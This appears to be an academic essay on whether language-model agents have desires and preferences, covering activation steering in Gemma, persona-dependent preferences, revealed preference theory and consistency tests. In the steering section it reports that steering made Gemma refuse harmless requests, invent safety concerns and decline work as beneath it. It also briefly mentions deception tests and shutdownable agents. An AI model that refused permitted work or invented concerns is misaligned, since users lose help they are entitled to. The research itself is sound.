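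A probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations, a technique called steering. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the preference vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. The largest change was 6% of the average size of the activations at that layer. With the largest change against a task, Gemma chose it about 1% of the time, and with the largest change in its favour, about 99%. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, partly to avoid incoherent output, but this matters little for an effect so large.

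The same method produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though the Qwen probe predicted choices better than the Gemma probe did. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction has a causal role, and for these two models the causal evidence comes from Gemma alone. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may respond differently to steering. A representationalist has to leave Qwen's case open, but the result isn't a problem for an interpretationist, who treats the choices themselves as the evidence.

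Even in Gemma, the vector seems better described as a general scale of how favourable something is in the present context than as a desire for a particular outcome, such as cheap cups. It separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations, and the order reversed when the prompt described a compulsive liar. In open conversation, steering backwards along the vector made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Steering forwards made it turn down some work as beneath it, and its stated willingness to help went from 0 out of 10 to 12 out of 10.

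We also learn little from the experiment about how the vector combines with beliefs. Gemma was choosing between tasks it could do immediately, so its beliefs about consequences hardly mattered. A useful further test would offer it gambles and vary the stated probability of an outcome, to check whether the vector's reading of that outcome stays the same while another part of the network tracks the probability. Without such a test, the vector is known to meet only half of the description of a desire as a state that works together with beliefs.

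### Preferences that change with the persona

Everything so far mainly concerns the default assistant. A persona is the character that a language model produces under a given prompt, and different personas of the same model can have quite different preferences. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to adopt several other personas, including a mathematician with no patience for open-ended tasks, a strategist who seeks influence, and an evil character. They wanted to know whether the vector they had found in the assistant also applied to these personas.

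If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its scores should predict another persona's choices no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. But on activations produced under the evil prompt, the assistant's probe gave scores that correlated with the evil persona's utilities at 0.24, a weak correlation that accounts for about 6% of the variation. For every pair of the seven personas, counting the assistant, a probe trained on either one predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's utilities did.

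Steering carried over more strongly. Pushing along the assistant's vector raised the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%, on average, across six persona prompts. When Gilg and colleagues applied a positive push to the words of the harmless task, the evil persona chose that task. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that the vector simply increases obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, a positive push would make the evil persona choose the harmful task no matter which task's words the push was applied to.

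The evil prompt also reversed how the vector scored finished replies in Gemma. The researchers took 500 harmful requests from an existing dataset, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic written by a language model, and added replies that complied. Under the default assistant, the vector scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones, but under the evil prompt it scored them 1.15 points higher. Gemma seems to have represented tasks as good along much the same direction in both cases, while the persona determined which tasks it represented that way. In Qwen, however, the evil prompt only narrowed the gap.

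All of these personas came from prompts, and transfer is less reliable when a character comes from fine-tuning. In the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary version predicted the preferences of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary version's own utilities did. But between Qwen's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, transfer was essentially zero in both directions. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may use shared representations for all their personas' preferences, while larger models have room to keep them separate. Two of their negative results come from the larger model, so size could explain the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and kind of training.

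The researchers found no clear sign that probes trained on several personas converge on the preferences of a single underlying agent. Such convergence might be expected if, as some people think, one agent with its own preferences is behind all of a model's personas. The researchers also report that several orthogonal directions track preferences on tasks like those used in training, so the preference vector should not be treated as the only representation of Gemma's preferences.

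### What instructions do to desires

The owner's instructions are also a kind of persona prompt. Her agent shops for cups because she told it to, and Goldstein and Levinstein count this among the features that complicate the case for desires in AI agents, because the agent's apparent goals come from an explicit request. Many agents also start each session with no memory of the last one, and several layers of training and prompting shape their behaviour with no clear order of priority.

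As evidence that models have desires, Goldstein and Levinstein cite coding agents, which break a large objective into smaller ones, run tests, and revise their plans when something fails. A creature with a desire also changes its plan while keeping its objective. They also cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. ChatGPT with GPT-3 tended to offer more after it had played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein read this as a sign of strategic ability, but the result is ambiguous. A player with fixed desires should change its offer after switching roles only if it has learned something. If it hasn't, the change looks like sensitivity to context.

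They think that sensitivity may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If a slight rewording changes what a model does, it is hard to describe the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They sketch two replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires, so the agent in a chess session wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. The other is that a single stable desire, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varied behaviour.

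The replies give different accounts of what the owner's request did. If each session is its own agent, her request created a desire for cheap cups. If the agent always wants to please the user, it only learned from the request that cheap cups would please her. She could test this by mentioning in passing, without changing the request, that her customers complain whenever cups arrive late. An agent that wants to please her should then give more weight to punctuality, while one that simply wants cheap cups that are due on time has no reason to. Either result would be easier to interpret if it held across many wordings, and Goldstein and Levinstein call for this kind of research. They judge the current evidence inconclusive, and think representationalists have better prospects of settling the matter, because researchers can inspect and edit everything inside a model.

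### Unknown beliefs and role-play

To explain an agent's actions, an interpreter usually starts by assuming either its beliefs or its goals. Smith and colleagues observe that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what animals want, so an animal's actions reveal what it believes. With language models, both are in doubt, so many different combinations of beliefs and goals could explain the same actions.

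In the example of the cups, the agent's choices don't determine its beliefs and desires separately. Let p be the agent's probability that Cedar will be punctual, and L the amount in dollars that it would give to avoid a late delivery. The expected cost of lateness is then (1 − p) × L, and the agent orders from Cedar as long as Birch is more expensive by more than this. If the owner varies the quotes and finds that the agent switches to Birch once the difference falls below 40 dollars, she learns that (1 − p) × L = 40. This is true of an agent with p = 0.9 and L = 400, but also of one with p = 0.95 and L = 800, or p = 0.6 and L = 100. Changing the prices further will not distinguish these agents.

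Telling the agent how often Cedar is late might reveal how much the agent minds lateness. If it believes that Cedar is late one time in five, the expected cost of lateness becomes 80, 160 or 20 dollars respectively. At the original quotes, where Birch costs 80 dollars more, the agent that minds lateness most should switch to Birch and the one that minds it least should stay with Cedar. Smolin and Wilder used the same idea in reverse when they stated the payoffs to recover beliefs.

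According to Smith and colleagues, context easily changes what a language model believes, but models also readily take a description of a situation as an invitation to play a part. An agent that reads about unreliable suppliers may come to believe that Cedar is unreliable, or it may continue a story about a cautious buyer. It orders from Birch in either case, so the order alone doesn't show which happened. Smith and colleagues raise this problem about tests for deception. Researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, which makes it unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone.

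The Gemma results don't remove this difficulty. An actor playing a murderer may keep track of what the murderer wants without wanting it, and Gemma under the evil prompt might do something similar. But the same objection can also be raised about the helpful assistant, which Gilg and colleagues regard as a persona that training has made the default. If playing a part rules out having preferences, the assistant may have none either, but if it doesn't, the evil persona could have them for as long as the conversation lasts.

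Some philosophers doubt that language models have the required mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses. They first defend it, arguing that even a new sentence from a model can inherit its meaning from human writing, and then raise a separate challenge to it. On either view, a model could write "I want the cheaper cups" without wanting anything, so its statements are poor evidence of what it wants. An order for the cups is better evidence, because the cups arrive whether or not the words in the order have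 literal meaning. Smith and colleagues note that in a plain conversation a model's words are its only actions, whereas an agent with tools can act against what it says.

### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to predict a system's behaviour without settling these disputes. A system has a quasi-desire for something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that desires it, and quasi-beliefs are defined in the same way. Interpretationists define desire itself like this, but Chalmers's definition of quasi-desire does not depend on their view being right. If the shop's agent quasi-desires cheap cups and quasi-believes that Cedar is the cheapest suitable supplier, it will order from Cedar, other things being equal. We can predict this without deciding whether the agent really wants anything. Chalmers attributes these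 states to the entity that persists through a conversation, not to the model as a whole. This resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that there is one agent per session.

The term "quasi-desire" doesn't solve the problem of instability, because behaviour that is too erratic can't be interpreted in terms of desires, whether or not the desires are real. Chalmers answers that a core of consistency is enough and that current models have one, even if in some areas they are too inconsistent to have any quasi-desires.

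A different worry is that the standard is too easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He feels that ELIZA and modern language models differ in kind, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has real desires.

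The definition still allows for a large difference between the two. From ELIZA's quasi-desire, we can predict that it will ask another question, but very little else. If a user had told ELIZA that their life story was in a file on the same computer, ELIZA would have asked a question about the file. A present-day agent with the same quasi-desire and permission to read files would probably open it.

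## Preferences as a summary of consistent choices

Economists set aside the question of real desires long before Chalmers did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to base the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without assuming that goods give people measurable amounts of satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. To be consistent, she must not buy the second basket at prices where she could still afford the first. A utility function can then serve as a compact summary of her choices. Economists call this approach revealed preference theory.

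An agent choosing between two suppliers at a time, from a list of 100, could face 4,950 pairs. If it never chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, one ranking of the 100 suppliers reproduces all 4,950 choices. A utility function is that ranking written as numbers. Bergemann and colleagues call "AI preferences" a shorthand for coherent behaviour in this sense.

### Economics without minds

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005, published as a book chapter in 2008), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend a strict version of this approach against economists who wanted to draw on psychology and brain research. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject that paper's view of economic science, which they break into three claims: that only evidence about choices should test an economic theory; that the content of a theory is what it implies about choices, so two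 theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some objective.

If the first two claims are right, a brain scan can't refute an economic theory, because the theory contains no claims about brains. In a review of the paper, Econlib (2006) compared such an attempt to using a study of the common cat to disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

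On this reading, "it wants to save money" and "its network gives higher scores to lower totals" would be the same theory of the coffee shop's agent, provided that both implied the same orders in every situation. Gemma's preferences would depend only on what it chooses, so the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in the model would be irrelevant to them.

Some alignment researchers also define preference this way. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. If an agent chose X 73% of the time, an economist using the random utility model would instead infer that it values X more than Y, by 1 unit on the logit scale. The shutdown researchers want agents that lack preferences between some outcomes, and they point out that no utility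 function can represent such an agent as maximising expected utility, even though its preferences are defined by its choices.

### When a utility function fits

Suppose the coffee shop's agent also buys dairy milk and oat milk. On Monday dairy costs 1 dollar a carton and oat costs 2, and the agent buys 2 cartons of dairy and 4 of oat. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 cartons of dairy and 2 of oat. It spends 10 dollars each day.

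Monday's basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 dollars on Tuesday, and Tuesday's basket would have cost 8 dollars on Monday. So on Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining 2 dollars on more milk. If it always values more milk, it must strictly prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, it must strictly prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's. No utility function that always rises with more of both goods is consistent with both purchases.

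The general test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Write pₜ for the prices at purchase t, xₜ for the basket the agent buys, and pₜ · xₛ for what basket xₛ would cost at those prices. The basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if the agent could have afforded xₛ when it bought xₜ, that is, if

pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ.

It is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. GARP requires that whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, xₜ did not cost less than xₛ when the agent bought xₛ:

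pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ.

The milk purchases violate this because Monday's basket is revealed preferred to Tuesday's, yet on Tuesday the agent spent 10 dollars when Monday's basket would have cost only 8.

By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if and only if maximizing some continuous, concave utility function that rises with more goods would have produced them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that the theorem works in both directions. A set of purchases that satisfies GARP can't fail any further test of this kind of rationality, because such a utility function must exist.

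The theorem also gives a way to construct one. The observer looks for a utility uₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra dollar at that purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ (pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ).

For the milk purchases, the right-hand side is −2λ in both directions. Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

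Now suppose the agent had bought 4 cartons of dairy and 3 of oat on Monday, and 3 of dairy and 4 of oat on Tuesday. Again it spends 10 dollars each time, but each basket would have cost 11 dollars on the other day. Neither purchase reveals anything about the other basket, so GARP holds. Setting both utilities to 0 and both values of λ to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the resulting utility function is, up to a constant, the smaller of

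dairy + 2 × oat and 2 × dairy + oat.

On Monday, the first amount equals what the agent spends, so no affordable basket can score more than 10. The basket with 4 of dairy and 3 of oat scores exactly 10. The same reasoning applies to Tuesday, using the second amount.

Real choices are seldom perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how inconsistent they are. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, does this by shrinking every budget by a factor e, so that xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ · xₛ ≤ e × pₜ · xₜ. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no violations remain. In the first milk example, the comparisons conflict when 8 dollars is less than 10e, so the CCEI is 0.8. In the second example, it is 1.

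A common interpretation of an index of 0.8 is that the agent wastes up to 20% of its budget, though Andrews notes that this kind of interpretation is disputed. The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one, but such ties are very unlikely when prices are drawn at random. Other measures are based on how much money a trader could extract from the agent. If the milk prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket on the day it cost 8 dollars and sell it to the agent on the other day for 10. The trader would make 4 dollars for every 20 the agent spends.

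A high score is weak evidence of stable preferences if random choices would usually score well too. Suppose a shopper spends its 10 dollars each day by picking a random point between all dairy and all oat. It fails GARP only if it buys less than 3⅓ cartons of the cheaper milk on both days, which happens one time in nine. The other eight times, it passes without having any stable preference. If the prices stayed the same and only the budget changed, a shopper that spent all its money could never fail. Evidence for a utility function therefore has to come from many budgets with prices different enough that the budget lines cross. Such data are much cheaper to collect from language models than from people.

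### Any behaviour maximises something

Even the shopper that fails GARP maximises a utility function if the observer is free to choose what the function is about. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

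Any behaviour maximises a reward that gives the agent 1 at each step for doing what it does and less for doing anything else. This works even for a robot that only twitches or an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Shah was arguing against the idea that very intelligent systems must pursue goals because they must look like utility maximisers. If any behaviour can be described as maximising utility, that description can't show that a system has goals.

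*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept (2019)* examines whether restricting what counts as an outcome would solve the problem. Its example is a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying 50 dollars each time. The traveller may simply like travelling in a loop, if outcomes are whole histories. But if outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, the trip looks incoherent, because he has paid 150 dollars to end up where he began.

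But this restriction rules out some reasonable goals. Someone may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and a single moment may not contain enough information to tell whether that happened. The restriction also doesn't show that the traveller's choices are inconsistent, because he returns slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip. An observer can call his choices inconsistent only after deciding that these differences don't matter. The post concludes that we should abandon formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour. Its author later lost confidence in its two definitions but kept its broad argument.

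That conclusion seems too strong where an observer can fix the relevant outcomes in advance. In the milk test, an outcome is a number of cartons of each kind, and the first set of purchases fails. The observer could make those purchases consistent by adding prices to the outcomes and saying that the agent likes whichever milk is more expensive. But if every new combination of prices created new outcomes with their own utilities, no purchase could count against the theory or help to predict the next one. Shah's function has the same defect. It lists what the agent does after each possible history, so it is as long as the behaviour it is supposed to summarise. A utility function over cartons is much shorter, can be wrong, and applies to prices the agent hasn't seen.

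The revealed-preference reading needs a claim about which features of the options matter. For example, the claim might be that a purchasing agent's orders depend on price, quantity and delivery time, but not on where a supplier appears on the page. Because this claim could be false, a good fit with the agent's choices is informative.

### What the agent thought it was buying

The agent in the first milk example bought more of whichever milk cost more, perhaps because it took a high price as a sign of quality. If so, it was trying to buy the better milk on both days, and its preferences could have been stable. Its purchases conflict only if it believed the milk was the same on both days. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has raised this objection to revealed preference theory, arguing that choices reveal preferences only to an observer who already knows something about the chooser's beliefs.

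Economists can partly answer this by inferring beliefs and preferences from the same choices. Andrews describes a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito for purchases of claims that pay out only in certain circumstances. Suppose the shop's agent can buy two kinds of ticket, one that pays a dollar if Cedar's next delivery is punctual and one that pays a dollar if it is late. When punctual tickets cost 90 cents and late tickets 10 cents, the agent buys more punctual tickets than late ones. When they cost 80 and 20 cents, it buys more late tickets. Assume that an extra dollar never becomes worth more to the agent as it gets more dollars, and is worth the same whether or not the cups arrive on time. Then the first purchase makes sense only if the agent thinks the probability of punctual delivery is at least 0.9, and the second only if it thinks the probability is at most 0.8. No single belief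 fits both purchases, and an observer can establish this without asking the agent what it believes.

The test works only if money is equally useful in both cases. If a late delivery would force the shop to buy emergency cups, the agent might buy late tickets as insurance. Echenique and Saito have a version of the test that allows for this, but it makes doubts about Cedar again hard to distinguish from a strong dislike of lateness.

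Wilder argues in a blog post on the psychology of language models that some standard of rationality is unavoidable here, since any behaviour fits some bizarre enough combination of beliefs and preferences. One standard he and a student have used is that a belief should summarise everything the agent knows about the question. Suppose the shop's agent gives Cedar a 0.8 chance of punctual delivery on each of 100 occasions, yet orders from Birch mostly when Cedar would have been late. The agent must have used information that its stated probability left out, so 0.8 isn't the belief behind its orders. This reply creates a problem for the revealed-preference reading, because an observer who uses a standard of rationality to identify beliefs has assumed part of what the normative reading asserts before measuring any preferences.

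### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose the agent regularly buys cups from a more expensive supplier listed at the top of the page. It may value the top position, or it may want cheap cups but be misled by the layout. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to settle questions like this. They wrote about AI systems that infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but the proof applies to any agent.

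An agent can be described by a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

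One might hope to choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three simple explanations are always available:

- The agent is indifferent to every outcome and follows a fixed routine.
- It rewards itself for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the most rewarding action.
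- It penalises itself for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the least rewarding action.

A short program can construct each of these three explanations from the behaviour. A sensible explanation, such as "it wants cheap cups but the layout biases it", must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and must specify which part is bias. So it won't be much simpler than the other three, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, in which the agent wants the opposite and always fails to get it. These results are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

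Gul and Pesendorfer could accept all of this. Their second claim implies that if the explanations imply the same choices, they are one theory, and it doesn't matter which one the observer writes down. This is a good reply for someone who only wants to predict orders in situations like those already observed, but it fails for someone who wants to help the agent's owner, because helping requires judging which orders were mistakes.

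It also fails once someone adds an incentive. The theory of Bergemann and colleagues adds the designer's reward to the agent's own utility. In the cup order, Cedar was worth 200 to the agent and Birch 160. Suppose the owner offers 50 points for ordering from Birch, each worth as much as a dollar. An agent that maximises total utility switches to Birch, which is now worth 210. The reversed agent, which gives Cedar −200 and Birch −160 and picks the lower number, also chose Cedar before the offer. The reward raises Birch to −110, so this agent stays with Cedar. It would switch if the owner charged it 50 points for ordering from Birch. The agent with the fixed routine ignores both the reward and the charge.

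Nobody seriously thinks that the shop's agent minimises its own utility, but people reject that idea because of a general assumption about agents, not because of the record of orders. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The possibility that the agent follows a fixed routine is harder to dismiss, because a language model that learned to take the lowest quote might do so whatever points its owner offered.

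### Whether economics needs mental states

Dietrich and List think economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real features of the mind, the way physicists treat electrons as real. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics shouldn't be reduced to brain science, but they think economists can still talk about minds, because desires and beliefs belong to a higher level of description than neurons.

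Dietrich and List mainly argue that a theory may be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, a theory tested only on purchases could still be about what shoppers want. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to purchases, since other sciences accept new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve. Psychology mostly gave up behaviourism after Noam Chomsky argued that it couldn't explain how children learn language. Children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that one would expect from random trial and error, which suggests that something in the mind limits what they try. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because parts of its theories have content that no general procedure for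 observing choices could reveal.

Dietrich and List distinguish two meanings of "revealed preference". Choices may be evidence of preferences that exist independently of them, or preferences may just be patterns of choice. Only the second view is behaviourist, and it is the one Bergemann and colleagues describe as metaphorical. An economist who holds the first view could accept every result about GARP and still read AI preferences literally.

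Johanna Thoma, another philosopher, has defended the behaviourist view against the objection from beliefs. She grants that economists need to know something about an agent's mind to say which options it is choosing between. In the milk example, they need to know whether the agent believes the cartons are equal in quality. But she argues that once economists have described the options, they can treat preferences as patterns of choice, and that the main reasons for doing so still hold.

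The disagreement depends partly on how much the description of the options must include. For a person buying milk, it may be very little. But a language model's choice can depend on page position and the phrasing of a question, which makes Thoma's concession more of a problem. If each layout and phrasing counts as a different option, the observer again has a utility function that can't be wrong. Otherwise, the model will fail some of the tests.

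Dietrich and List's point about evidence is also stronger for language models than for shoppers, because researchers can record every activation in a model. Gemma's preference vector still tracked its choices when the prompt changed, which a utility function fitted under the old prompt could not have done. But anyone who can run the model under the new prompt to read its activations can also observe its choices, so the internal evidence may not add much for prediction alone. It would add more if it showed that the model only looks indifferent to an incentive, or if the choices that matter were too dangerous to test.

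### What a fitted utility function predicts

Suppose the agent made the two consistent milk purchases, first 4 cartons of dairy and 3 of oat, then 3 of dairy and 4 of oat. How well these predict its next purchase depends on the new prices. If both kinds cost 1 dollar and the agent has 7 dollars to spend, it can afford either of its earlier baskets. To stay consistent, it must buy between 3 and 4 cartons of each. Every utility function that fits the two purchases implies this range, so the prediction is quite precise.

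The functions give different predictions at other prices. Suppose dairy costs 1 dollar, oat costs 4, and the agent has 16 dollars. The function constructed above predicts 16 cartons of dairy and no oat. Another function, the smallest of dairy/3, oat/3 and (dairy + oat)/7, fits the two purchases just as well and predicts 4 cartons of dairy and 3 of oat. The data rule out only baskets with more than 3 cartons of oat. Reporting the forecast of a single fitted function therefore makes the prediction look much more certain than it is. Observing purchases at prices closer to the new ones would reduce this uncertainty.

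A utility function over cartons also predicts that rewording the request will not change the model's choice. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions, describing each choice in several ways, and counting it as a violation if the choice changes with the description. He doesn't require consistency between roles. This works well for clear cases: "Buy milk for the café" and "please get the café's milk" should lead to the same order, but a model playing a thrifty student may reasonably buy different milk from one playing a hotel manager. The right treatment is less clear when the owner adds that her customers care about the environment. If the addition is only a rewording, the fitted function predicts the same order as before, but if it is a new instruction, the function predicts nothing until someone observes more purchases.

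New incentives raise a similar problem, because orders at varied prices show how the agent trades dollars against late cups but not how much it values a point. Let k be a point's value to the agent in dollars. The offer of 50 points for ordering from Birch should succeed if 50k is more than the 40 dollars by which the agent favours Cedar, which means k must be above 0.8. If the owner makes the offer and the agent switches, a point is worth more than 80 cents to it. If it doesn't switch, she can offer 500 points, and another refusal would show that a point is worth no more than 8 cents to it. An agent that ignores points would refuse every offer, so she could never quite distinguish it from one that values them very little.

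## How consistent language models' choices are

A utility function fitted to the agent's milk orders is useful only if the agent chooses consistently, and there are several kinds of consistency. The agent might make consistent choices under one prompt but order differently when the owner rewords her request. It might say it puts punctuality first and then order from the cheapest supplier. It might also answer short questions consistently but behave erratically over a month of buying for the shop. Most experiments test choices under a fixed prompt, and a good result there is little evidence of the other kinds of consistency.

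### Choices under one prompt

Early evidence suggested that language models choose consistently. Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and consumption. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) cite this study as evidence of high consistency, sometimes higher than people's.

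But a test with two goods is easy to pass. With only a few budgets, even random choices often pass. Adding budgets makes random choices likelier to fail, but an agent following a simple rule can still pass. Suppose the shop's agent always spends half its budget on dairy milk and half on oat. Its purchases will never conflict, whatever the prices, because this rule maximises the utility function dairy × oat. An agent that always bought equal numbers of cartons, or only the cheaper milk, would also score perfectly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's choices will be consistent when no such rule is available.

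*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, had 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of outcomes as different as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. It then fitted a utility to each outcome, so that a model should tend to choose the outcome with the higher utility, and measured how accurately these utilities reproduced the choices. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Larger models produced fewer cycles than smaller ones, and the fitted utilities reproduced their choices more accurately. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the same comparison was presented in different ways.

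These trends support the revealed-preference reading, but a forced choice can make a ranking look more meaningful than it is. A model must pick one of the two outcomes even if nothing in its training relates to horses. If it always picks the outcome listed first, and researchers average over both orders, it will look indifferent even though its choices follow a strict rule unrelated to the outcomes.

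### Position and the ranking underneath

Buchanan and Foster measured how much position matters. They gave 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and had them answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every model favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, were rare. Of the triples in which a cycle was possible, the share without one ranged from 86% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for several other models.

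However, when both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models put more than 95% of the probability on one letter, on average. Buchanan and Foster therefore corrected for position before testing for cycles, by presenting each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose the coffee shop's agent gives Cedar a logit 0.4 higher than Birch's on the merits, and adds 1.5 to whichever supplier comes first. The first supplier then leads by 1.9 when it is Cedar and by 1.1 when it is Birch. Half the difference is 0.4, which matches Cedar's lead on the merits. Yet the agent orders from Cedar 87% of the time when Cedar comes first and only 25% when it comes second. The low rate of cycles applies to the corrected ranking, and the models' actual choices could be much less consistent.

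The appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper shows that position bias affects some choices between different portfolios. This contradicts their claim that the bias has no economic consequence because it matters only between identical ones. In the seven open-weight models, position never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both risk and return. But when the portfolio with the higher return also carried more risk, the models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time. When the two portfolios had equal fitted utilities, they did so 42% of the time. The test with identical portfolios also predicts poorly which models this affects. Gemma 4 31B had the most extreme bias in that test, but position decided only 4% of its trade-offs between risk and return, compared with 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the mildest bias.

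Irrelevant options changed the models' choices too. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, which shouldn't affect the odds between those two. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same, and it ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A fifteenfold change in the odds would give a score of 0.12. Such a change may leave the model favouring the same portfolio, but it makes the strength of the preference hard to interpret. A designer needs that strength to calculate how large an incentive must be.

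It is unclear whether reasoning helps. Buchanan and Foster asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before they chose, and the position bias grew in all four. In one of them it also changed direction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the opposite for a different measure. They tested whether models obey the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory:

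- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: its preferences don't form cycles.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third option is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

Across model families and sizes, models with a thinking mode, which generate reasoning before they answer, complied more often than models without one. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without this mode often fail even basic requirements and shouldn't serve as economic agents.

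That verdict is hard to reconcile with the almost perfect transitivity in the portfolio experiment, where none of the models used thinking. That test may have been easier, because the portfolios differed in only two numbers and the correction removed the effect of position. The two results on reasoning also concern different things, since learning to reason during training may help a model more than asking a small model for an explanation does. A model can also comply better with the axioms and still have a persistent bias towards the first option.

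Training can reduce some of these faults. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios with a set degree of risk aversion and to ignore the position of the options. On new portfolios, its score for treating identical options alike rose from 0.84 to 0.99, and the risk aversion estimated from its choices was very close to the target.

### The same decision in other words

To summarise each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster used the utility function

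expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. They estimated β with their original prompt, with a compact table, and with a version that replaced words such as "choose" with synonyms. The portfolios were the same each time. For Gemma 4, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Ministral 3 8B, it was 0.0114 with the original prompt and about 0.0043 with both alternatives. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 when the options came in a table, which made the model nearly indifferent to risk.

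The practical effect depends on the decision. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 30%. Their utilities are 6 − 261β and 12 − 1,044β, so the safer portfolio is better if β is above about 0.0077. Ministral favours the safer portfolio under the original prompt and the riskier one under either alternative, but its logits respond only weakly to utility. Ignoring the effect of position, the fitted model implies that Ministral would pick the safer portfolio 57% of the time under the original prompt and 43% of the time with the table, so an owner who saw only a few choices might not notice the change.

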